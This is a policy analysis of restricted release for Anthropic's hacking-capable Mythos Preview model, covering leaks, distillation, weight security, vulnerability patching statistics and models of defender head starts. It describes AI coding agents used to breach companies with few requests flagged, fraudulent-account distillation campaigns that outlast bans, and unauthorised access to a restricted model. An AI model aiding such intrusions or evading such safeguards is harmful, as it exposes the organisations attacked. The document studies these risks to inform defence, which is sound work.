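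Lindner also inferred that if a random online group could get in, China already had. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had a similar suspicion, and that this was one reason for the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw its models. But Albergotti's only source for this is an unnamed person, and it is unclear which organisation got in or how. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the order. Access by a state is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it.

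### Misuse by permitted users

Attackers don't always need restricted capabilities to leak. In June 2026, researchers at OALABS described a low-skilled hacker who had used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to break into at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that they recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions from a server. Across those sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, according to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Those ten requests were at most about 1% of the total, assuming each session contained at least one request.

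Both models were on general release, so this case is better evidence about public hosted access with safeguards than about access for selected users. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. That is a fairly good argument for vetting users. This hacker seems unlikely to have had access through any of Anthropic's 50 organisations, although a developer that vets an organisation has not vetted everyone who works there.

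*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on notable cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives the narrower policy some support. Only one case, of distillation, involved Mythos-class models or Fable, the public version of Mythos with its riskiest functions blocked. However, few people could use those models for most of that period, and Anthropic could only list misuse it had detected.

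### Stolen weights

No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have been made public. The nearest case in this debate is the leak of Stable Diffusion's weights, which Stability AI was about to publish anyway. The available evidence is therefore about how well companies protect their weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, provides the usual standard for judging how well a company protects a model's weights. The report describes 38 ways to attack the weights and five security levels, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the company a priority target.

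AI companies don't announce which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that perhaps a few were starting on level 4. If that is still right, a determined state could probably steal the weights of most leading models.

This won't change soon. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff, because those take years to plan.

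A model can be stolen even if its developer never releases it, because the weights exist as soon as training ends. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies' security already falls short of what their most advanced internal models require. Withholding a model is still somewhat safer than hosting it for selected users, which gives attackers some additional ways to reach it. But the risk of theft is a poor argument for open release, which gives the weights to everyone. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, though a criminal group might sell it or post it online.

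### Distillation

Distillation is the best-documented kind of leak. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories mainly targeted coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. New accounts replaced those Anthropic banned, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

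The later figures are larger. The Standard (2026) reports that in a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

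Alibaba had no comment on the letter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Fortune had covered the February accusations as a dispute over the line between theft and standard industry practice. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to the false accounts and broken terms of service. For restricted release, this legal question matters less than how much of the capability gets out.

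There is much less agreement on that. In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. They also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only weeks before Kimi K3, so any copying must have been quick.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. A count of exchanges doesn't show what a model learned from them. Just Security reports that OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with the companies they accuse. The agencies' agreement gives the accusations some support, though the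 agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data.

Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 writes before it answers, and another on summaries of that reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, the first scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%, according to Xu (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes copying less useful, but the comparison doesn't show how much either model gained over ordinary training.

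A laboratory can't distil a model that it can't query, so when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it made a distillation campaign of millions of exchanges much harder. Kimi K3's failure in July to produce even one of the most serious browser exploits is consistent with this. But distillers can use another model instead. The agencies say that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step attack. Blocking answers about hacking may not be enough either, since Moonshot found that ordinary coding data gave its model most of its hacking skill.

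Anthropic announced better defences in October, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that they cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Xu reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting, and had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning distillers away. If the same cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would still get through, and the higher figure is close to the total for the three February campaigns. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's estimate is for reasoning text, not exchanges.

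Distillers can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale says is much harder to stop than direct attacks. US export controls also don't cover distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, said that querying a model "is not exporting the model" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

### Methods and flaws

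A developer's training methods can leak even if no files are stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways techniques and design know-how can leak from an AI company. Sometimes a brief conversation or a look at someone's screen is enough. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are also in documents, messages and people's heads. To protect those methods from the most capable states, it might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Few researchers would want to work under these measures, which would probably slow them down.

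There seems to be no public case of a rival stealing the method behind Mythos. The documented leaks of knowledge are smaller. An unsecured database revealed the model's existence before its launch, and the information taken from Mercor helped the Discord group find the model.

Details of the flaws that a restricted model finds can leak even if the model stays secure. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. When a developer publishes a fix for open code, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong, then target people who have not updated. Fortune warned in April that AI now finds and exploits flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. But knowledge of a flaw loses its value once users install the fix.

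### Is a leaking restriction theatre?

Some critics would say that a restriction that leaks only reassures the public, because serious attackers get in anyway. Uren comes close to this view, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Supporters of restriction reply that a leak to a few people is far from access for everyone. Defenders still get the head start that Mavroudis described to Nature as long as most attackers get the capability later.

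The argument that restricted release is theatre holds only if at least one of three things is true: the few outsiders who get in would have done most of the damage; they can pass the capability on, as they could with a copy of the weights; or an open substitute arrives so soon that the restriction hardly matters. The reply holds only if harm depends a good deal on the number of attackers and the developer notices intruders and cuts them off.

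The harm from a leak depends heavily on who gets access, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a developer publishes a model and a million people download it, including 1,000 attackers: 980 ordinary criminals and 20 highly skilled groups, such as state agencies. Now suppose the developer restricts the model instead, and 100 unauthorised users get in, all of them attackers. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm an ordinary criminal does with the model.

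| Harm done by one skilled group | A million downloads | 100 intruders, including all 20 skilled groups | 100 intruders, including 5 skilled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1,000 | 100 (90% less) | 100 (90% less) |
| 50 units | 1,980 | 1,080 (45% less) | 345 (83% less) |
| 1,000 units | 20,980 | 20,080 (4% less) | 5,095 (76% less) |

The restriction is nearly useless only if skilled groups do nearly all the harm and nearly all of them get in. If most of them stay out, it prevents most of the harm, even when each skilled group is a thousand times as dangerous as an ordinary criminal. The example also leaves out how long people keep access, which favours restriction. The Discord group had the model for two weeks, whereas someone who downloads a model can keep it for good. But if one of the hundred intruders obtains the weights and posts them, the million downloads may follow, so hosting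 the model probably matters more than keeping the list of users short.

The OALABS case supports both sides. One unskilled man broke into at least 14 companies, so ordinary attackers can together do a lot of harm, and keeping a stronger model from hundreds of them has some value. But he used models that were already public, and Uren thinks a downloadable model would now work just as well for him. Restricting Mythos Preview could not have stopped him, only denied him its extra skill at writing exploits.

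The argument that restricted release is theatre is stronger in the case of state agencies, which may be able to steal weights and can afford large distillation campaigns. It would be unwise to rely on restricted release to keep a capability from them, but restriction may still work against the many attackers who can do neither.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access works only in the short term and draws money and attention away from repairing weak systems. It accepts, however, that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Most supporters of restricted release also expect the delay to last only months, so the disagreement is largely about whether the delay leads to more repairs or fewer.

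## Whether defenders use the head start

For a delay to make software safer, someone has to find and fix its flaws while attackers still lack the model. This takes five steps. A model finds what looks like a flaw, and a person confirms that it is real. The finder then tells the maintainer, the company or volunteer who looks after the software. The maintainer writes a fix, or patch, which protects users only once they install it.

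An attacker can skip most of these steps. He needs one flaw that works against his target and a program to exploit it, and he doesn't have to wait for a maintainer or for thousands of users. That is probably why Mavroudis thinks attackers may benefit first if everyone gets a model on the same day. A head start, which Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, therefore has to be long enough for defenders to finish all five steps.

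### Coordinated disclosure

Software security already has a policy of delay for single flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer privately and keeps quiet while the maintainer writes a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May project update, describes the usual convention, which Anthropic also follows, of publishing the flaw after 90 days or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

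Arora, Telang and Xu analysed the best length for such a delay in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a vendor decides when to release a patch, and a planner acting for the public decides how long to keep the flaw secret. A longer secret period gives the vendor more time but leaves users exposed to any attacker who finds the flaw independently. Because the vendor bears only part of its users' losses, it tends to patch later than is best for the public. The planner can therefore improve the outcome by shortening the secret period, which pushes the vendor to patch sooner.

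Different groups do sometimes find the same flaw independently. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, notes that the startup AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Several other flaws on Anthropic's list seem to have had patches before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders can find these flaws with other tools, some attackers presumably can too.

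Restricting a model resembles coordinated disclosure but differs in two ways. Someone who reports a flaw can tell the maintainer exactly what to fix, whereas most maintainers learned from the announcement of Mythos Preview only that their software probably had flaws. Defenders also had no fixed deadline, because Anthropic tied wider release to its own safeguards. Their only deadline was the unknown date when a rival would match the model.

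A deadline might not have helped much anyway. Deadlines work on companies that could patch faster but would rather spend the money elsewhere, but many maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, are volunteers already short of time.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In Project Glasswing, about 50 partners searched mostly their own software and found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within a month. As part of the project, Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It has published step-by-step counts only for the open-source work.

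The table combines the May update with later totals from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) preserved the dashboard's May totals in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November totals come from the dashboard as Anthropic (2026) updated it on 2 November and include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Step | High or critical flaws, 22 May | All flaws, 22 May | All flaws, 2 November |
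|---|---|---|---|
| A model suspects a flaw | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewers confirm that it is real | 1,587 | Not published | 6,009 |
| The maintainer receives a report | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| The maintainer patches it | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Users install the patch | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real but that only 1,094 were high or critical. In its review of the months after the Mythos announcement, Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme, overstates that last number by nearly half because it treats all 1,587 as high or critical. The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers asked for findings straight away.

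In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) warned that nobody could judge the model's showcased successes without knowing how many false alarms it raised. Later figures mostly resolve this concern, since 94% of the findings the firms had reviewed by November were real. However, the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of all candidates, and Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first, so the rest may contain more false alarms.

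Patching vulnerabilities was much slower than finding them. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the people who fix open-source software were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

The November figures, which came more than five months after the May update, make the first reason look weak. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company has since removed duplicate reports from its count, so the true share may be somewhat lower. But duplicates would have to make up a very large part of the total to change the conclusion.

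Maintainers got faster. They had patched 6% of reported flaws by May and 12% by November. But the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled over that period, from 1,499 to 4,458, because maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day. At three a day, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years, even if no one reported another flaw.

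That estimate is too pessimistic in one respect. Some reported flaws don't need a patch because they are false alarms or are in code that attackers can't normally reach. Maintainers also seem to fix the worst flaws first. By May, they had patched 14% of the reported flaws rated high or critical but only about 2% of the others. If the same was true in November, the dangerous part of the backlog was shrinking faster than the total suggests.

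By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so most of the reports that didn't lead to a patch stalled after the reply, when someone had to write one. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this average presumably leaves out flaws that still have no patch.

Confirmed flaws were also waiting to be reported. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that went through the firms. Others had already reported some of the remaining flaws, but Anthropic also says that many are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Another 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without an independent check, which speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers with more checking to do. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers as already under more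 stress than ever, partly because of AI-generated bug reports. The foundation is a Glasswing partner, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the project's difficulties.

### Companies that fix their own code

The results look much better where the same organisation finds the flaw and writes the patch. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release.

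Microsoft, another founding partner, also began to patch far more vulnerabilities. It fixed 55 in its February update (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday February 2026*), though that was well below its recent average. It fixed 198 in June (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday June 2026*) and 570 in July (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*). These company-wide totals don't show how many of the flaws Mythos Preview found. The timing is consistent with Mythos Preview contributing to the rise, but other tools and extra staff could explain part of it.

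Anthropic has said how many serious flaws its partners found but not how many they fixed. It withholds the details to protect users who have not yet updated their software, which is reasonable but makes the most successful part of the project the hardest to check.

Results from a public model are more awkward for supporters of restricted release. In May, Anthropic offered business customers Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. In three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas volunteers had to work through the disclosure process. The flaws may also have been easier to fix, and the figure doesn't measure how serious they were. Even so, much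 of the repair work evidently did not require Mythos.

### Was finding flaws ever the bottleneck?

Aspen Digital writes that finding vulnerabilities "has stopped being the constraint", and Anthropic agrees that checking, reporting and patching now limit progress. Some critics go further and say that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* gives them some support by noting that organisations have for years taken weeks or months to install existing patches.

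Finding flaws was a limit for companies with plenty of engineers. Mozilla could not have fixed 271 flaws that it didn't know about, and several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. But a better way to find bugs doesn't help a volunteer fix the long list they already have.

The repair bottleneck makes each month of head start less useful, which weakens the case for restricted release. But it also weakens the case for giving everyone the model at once, because more users would find more flaws for the same maintainers to fix. Wider access would help most where people can repair their own code, and least in the open-source projects that many other organisations depend on.

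More delay can still help if someone funds the slow steps. Anthropic has donated money to open-source security groups and is supporting an effort to help maintainers sort through reports. The models can write patches as well as find flaws, but maintainers are responsible for their software and will still want to check the patches. If AI made that checking much faster, the numbers above would soon be out of date.

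### Attackers can work from the patch

In the last step, users need to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. To measure how quickly Mythos Preview can turn published patches into attacks, Anthropic's security researchers gave it notes on software patches and asked it to work out the flaws and write exploits. It produced eight working exploits within 12 hours, six of them in the first six, according to the newsletter essay *The Day After Mythos*. The researchers concluded that one person without special expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars.

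Attackers were already exploiting vulnerabilities quickly, and defenders have become slower to repair them. Aspen Digital cites the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that puts the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first use in an attack at under one day. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used, and Aspen Digital reports that the median time to resolve one fully has risen from 32 days to 43.

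These two figures describe only flaws that attackers chose to use, so they do not mean that every flaw leaves its users exposed for six weeks. Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of known vulnerabilities. At that rate, they would eventually exploit about 250 to 300 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. But that rate comes from a time when writing an exploit took an expert, and it will probably rise as models make the work easier.

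A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so it can temporarily increase the danger to people who install updates slowly. If the head start ends just after maintainers publish thousands of patches, these users could be worse off than if it ended a few months later, when more of them have updated. Anthropic warns that a patch may not be widely installed, so its count of patches doesn't measure how many users are protected.

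### How long was the head start?

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher the company pays to stress-test its models, tried Mythos that month and was staggered by what he saw, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the delay that followed. In a post on 21 October, he said that the company waited until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready, to make such models generally available. Before that, it had shared them only with a few partners for defensive work. He wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. He listed the decision among nine that he said had hurt the company commercially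 but made AI safer.

Four months is a fair measure of what Anthropic gave up by delaying, but not of the head start defenders got. Anthropic announced the partners' access on 7 April and released Fable 5 nine weeks later, on 9 June. Because Fable 5 came with its riskiest functions blocked, though, defenders kept their head start over most attackers until those attackers could get a substitute. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic described a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as nearly matching Mythos at exploits, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were available by early November.

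So defenders with access had roughly six or seven months before most attackers could get a comparable model. When Anthropic updated its dashboard on 2 November, that period was ending or had ended, and 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. Some of those flaws are not public, so an attacker would still have to find them, but these models are good at finding flaws.

The timing of the June release also depended on Anthropic's safeguards rather than on how much vulnerable software had been fixed. Less than three weeks earlier, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If the safeguards work, releasing the model before most flaws are patched is defensible, since a public model that refuses to write exploits doesn't make unpatched software much more dangerous. If the safeguards fail, attackers get a powerful tool while most of those flaws are still open.

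Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought Anthropic should not have held the model back from the public. He urged the company to release a version that refused hacking tasks, even if it refused too much at first, because a developer learns much more about a model once it is in general use. Fable 5 was close to what he had asked for. His proposal would have given ordinary users the model's other abilities sooner, but the refusals would also have blocked people who wanted to search their own code for flaws.

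Anthropic is now delaying another model, this time to improve its safeguards. On 30 November, the company said that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it during that time. Amodei added that the delay could continue if progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The delay also gives defenders elsewhere six more weeks to patch flaws they already know about, but flaws that only the new model can find will stay hidden unless someone uses it to look for them.

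### Who was left out

The first 50 or so organisations were mostly large American technology companies. Just Security points out that they did not include under-resourced organisations such as schools, hospitals and utilities, and that European allies felt sidelined. The choice was sensible for a short project, because a flaw fixed at Apple or Microsoft is fixed for everyone who installs the update, and no other group of 50 could have protected as many people. By early June Anthropic had begun to add more organisations, about 150 in over 15 countries according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

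How much the partners' fixes protect other people depends on the kind of software. Browsers usually update themselves, so most Firefox users probably got Mozilla's fixes without doing anything. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that would let an attacker run a convincing fake website for a bank. The maintainers have fixed it, but the fix protects a device only after its manufacturer or owner installs it. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, and some will probably never get an update.

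Other weaknesses can't be fixed by someone else's patch. A hospital may depend on an old system that its maker no longer supports, or may have set up its network badly. Anthropic can't search all of this software itself. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed software only where the company has permission to test it. Schneier on Security adds that language models do best on material like their training data, such as widely used open-source code. Specialised medical or industrial programs are less likely to resemble that material, so the model may be weakest on the software used by the organisations that were left out.

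Just Security expects many of these organisations to move to cloud services run by the few companies with early access. A small hospital could then benefit from Microsoft's or Google's repairs without its own security team, but it would depend more on those companies. The move would also take much longer than seven months.

Aspen Digital wants the US government to help critical infrastructure get AI tools instead of concentrating on restrictions. It also warns that a programme which hands out models without people to check the results "delivers noise without signal". That warning applies to much of the debate about who should have been given access. A utility with two overworked technicians would have gained less from access to Mythos Preview in April than from a third technician to install existing patches.

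## When delay helps and when it backfires

A restriction makes people safer if it mostly delays attackers, but it can backfire if it mostly delays defenders. Commey turned this idea, premise 5 of the argument for restricted release, into a mathematical model, most of which needs only school mathematics. The model makes fairly clear what supporters and opponents of restriction would have to measure to settle their disagreement, but hardly anyone has measured it so far.

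### Where the idea comes from

After the argument over GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. For defenders, it also depends on how many people would work on a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it can be spread. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves.

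These factors explain why some fields publish more than others. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the patch automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect people from a nuclear explosion.

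Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication is more often harmful in AI than in software security, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. This worry applies less to Mythos Preview than to GPT-2, because Mythos Preview finds flaws in software, which developers can patch. But it still applies to flaws in devices that never receive updates.

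Commey also starts from marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) measures this as the risk open models add compared with closed models and older tools such as web search. To assess it, a researcher has to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk the open model adds, ask how easily new defences could deal with that risk, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies and found that six left out at least part of this.

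In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people but low for finding software flaws. Their judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not much change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview put both assumptions in doubt, and restricted release is largely an attempt to give defenders that better access.

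They also warned that marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding. Commey includes both and calculates the effects separately for each group.

### Three groups and four policies

The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute when a developer restricts an AI model. Opportunistic attackers misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect software, and the restriction shuts most of them out.

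Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and minimally restricted open weights. In the defender-first window, only selected defenders have access to the model for a time τ, and then the developer publishes the weights with safeguards. Sophisticated attackers remove such safeguards, but many opportunistic attackers don't.

Under a restriction, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ_S per year and defenders at a rate of λ_D. Each rate is the total across all of a group's routes, including theft, distillation, its own development and a rival's release. The rates are constant, so a group that has waited a year is no closer to success than one that has just started. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years.

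Commey's main example uses λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

The model also discounts the future at a rate ρ, which is 0.35 a year in the example. This rate can represent a constant risk that the capability stops mattering, perhaps because something better replaces it. A group then benefits only if its substitute arrives first. When two events have constant rates, the chance that one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of both rates, so the group's chance is λ/(λ + ρ). This fraction is also the share of all discounted time during which the group has the capability.

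For sophisticated attackers this share is 0.95/1.30, or 73%, and for defenders it is 0.70/1.05, or 67%. Because the share rises with λ, restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. Commey calls this access inversion.

Attackers probably find substitutes faster while the only routes are theft, false accounts and intermediaries, because most defenders obey the law. Once a strong open model is released, both groups can download it on the same day. If such releases add 1.0 to both rates, the shares become 85% and 83%, and the gap between them shrinks from about six percentage points to two. So access inversion seems to be a problem mainly in the months before an open substitute appears.

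### What release adds to each group

Access inversion doesn't show that release is better, because release also gives the capability to people who would never have found a substitute. To compare the groups, suppose the model is worth an amount q to a group that has it. Under restriction, the group has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Under immediate release it has the model for certain. Release therefore raises its expected capability at time t by

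q × e^(−λt)

The table shows the result after one year. The last column uses Commey's example values, in which the model is slightly more useful for attack (q = 1.10) than for defence (q = 0.95).

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by release if q = 1 | Added by release with Commey's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
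| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | Nearly 1 | Not given |

If the model is equally useful to defenders and sophisticated attackers, release helps defenders more at every date, because more of them would still lack a substitute. With Commey's values, the model is more useful for attack, so release helps defenders more only after about seven months. Before then, few attackers would have found a substitute, and the model's greater usefulness for attack outweighs the difference in how quickly the two groups find one.

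Other values can reverse the result. If λ_S is 0.2 and λ_D is 1.5, release adds 0.82 for sophisticated attackers after a year but only 0.22 for defenders. This could describe a capability that defenders can easily buy from another company but attackers would struggle to build or steal.

Opportunistic attackers gain the most from release, so the case against it depends heavily on how much harm they would do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Concordia AI and Z.ai, that well-resourced attackers are the main concern for the largest open models, because these models are hard to run and adapt. That difficulty matters less to attackers who rent a model.

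Restricting a new model doesn't weaken a state that already has an equivalent one, but it may weaken the defenders that state attacks. Commey finds that in this case open release with safeguards is better if its yearly gains, minus the yearly harm from extra opportunistic misuse, exceed ρ times the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. Restriction can still be right if it keeps enough other people from misusing the model.

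### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window succeeds if the selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. In Commey's example, defenders take nearly five months on average to finish, which corresponds to a rate of 2.5 a year.

This is another race. Defenders finishing and attackers finding a substitute together have a rate of μ + λ_S, so the chance that at least one of these has happened by time τ is 1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ). The chance that the defenders came first is their share of the total rate, μ/(μ + λ_S). Multiplying the two gives

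chance of success = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

| Length of the window | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 32% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 7 months | 63% |
| 12 months | 70% |
| Endless | 72% |

Lengthening the window soon stops helping, because attackers find substitutes while the slowest defenders are still working. Faster repair helps more. If defenders worked twice as fast, a four-month window would succeed about 72% of the time, as often as an endless window at the old speed. A developer may therefore do better to pay for patches than to wait longer. In the worst case Commey gives, with μ = 0.5 and λ_S = 4, even an endless window succeeds only 11% of the time.

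Patching in the open-source part of Project Glasswing looks slower than in Commey's example. By Anthropic's November update, maintainers had patched about 39% of the flaws reported by May, on the most generous count. That implies a patching rate of at most about 1.1 a year. With Commey's λ_S, a four-month window would then succeed about 27% of the time and an unlimited one about 54%. These estimates are rough, and companies that fixed their own code were probably much faster.

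Assuming a constant rate is probably too pessimistic for sophisticated attackers who have to wait for a rival's model, since training one takes time. If they all got a substitute after exactly 1.05 years, the endless window would succeed about 93% of the time instead of 72%. But the early risk that a constant rate implies is realistic for leaks, since the Discord group got into Mythos Preview on the first day.

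### A game about when to release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same window as a game. An AI laboratory first decides how long to keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race over software flaws week by week, each choosing the best reply to the other.

The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker needs only the flaw and an exploit, or the published patch. Each step has a fixed chance of succeeding in a given week, and a better model raises that chance. If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps with the chances that Landolt and colleagues use gives these average times for a single flaw:

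| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender has shipped a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| The defender has Mythos Preview, the attacker Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model makes both faster but doubles the attacker's lead from about one and a half weeks to three. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. In the full game, the attacker strikes in 34% of weeks after a public release of Mythos Preview. This falls to 27% if the defender gets a 24-week head start, the best length when the game had two flaws. Withholding the model from everyone does worse than the head start because the defender is also left with the old model.

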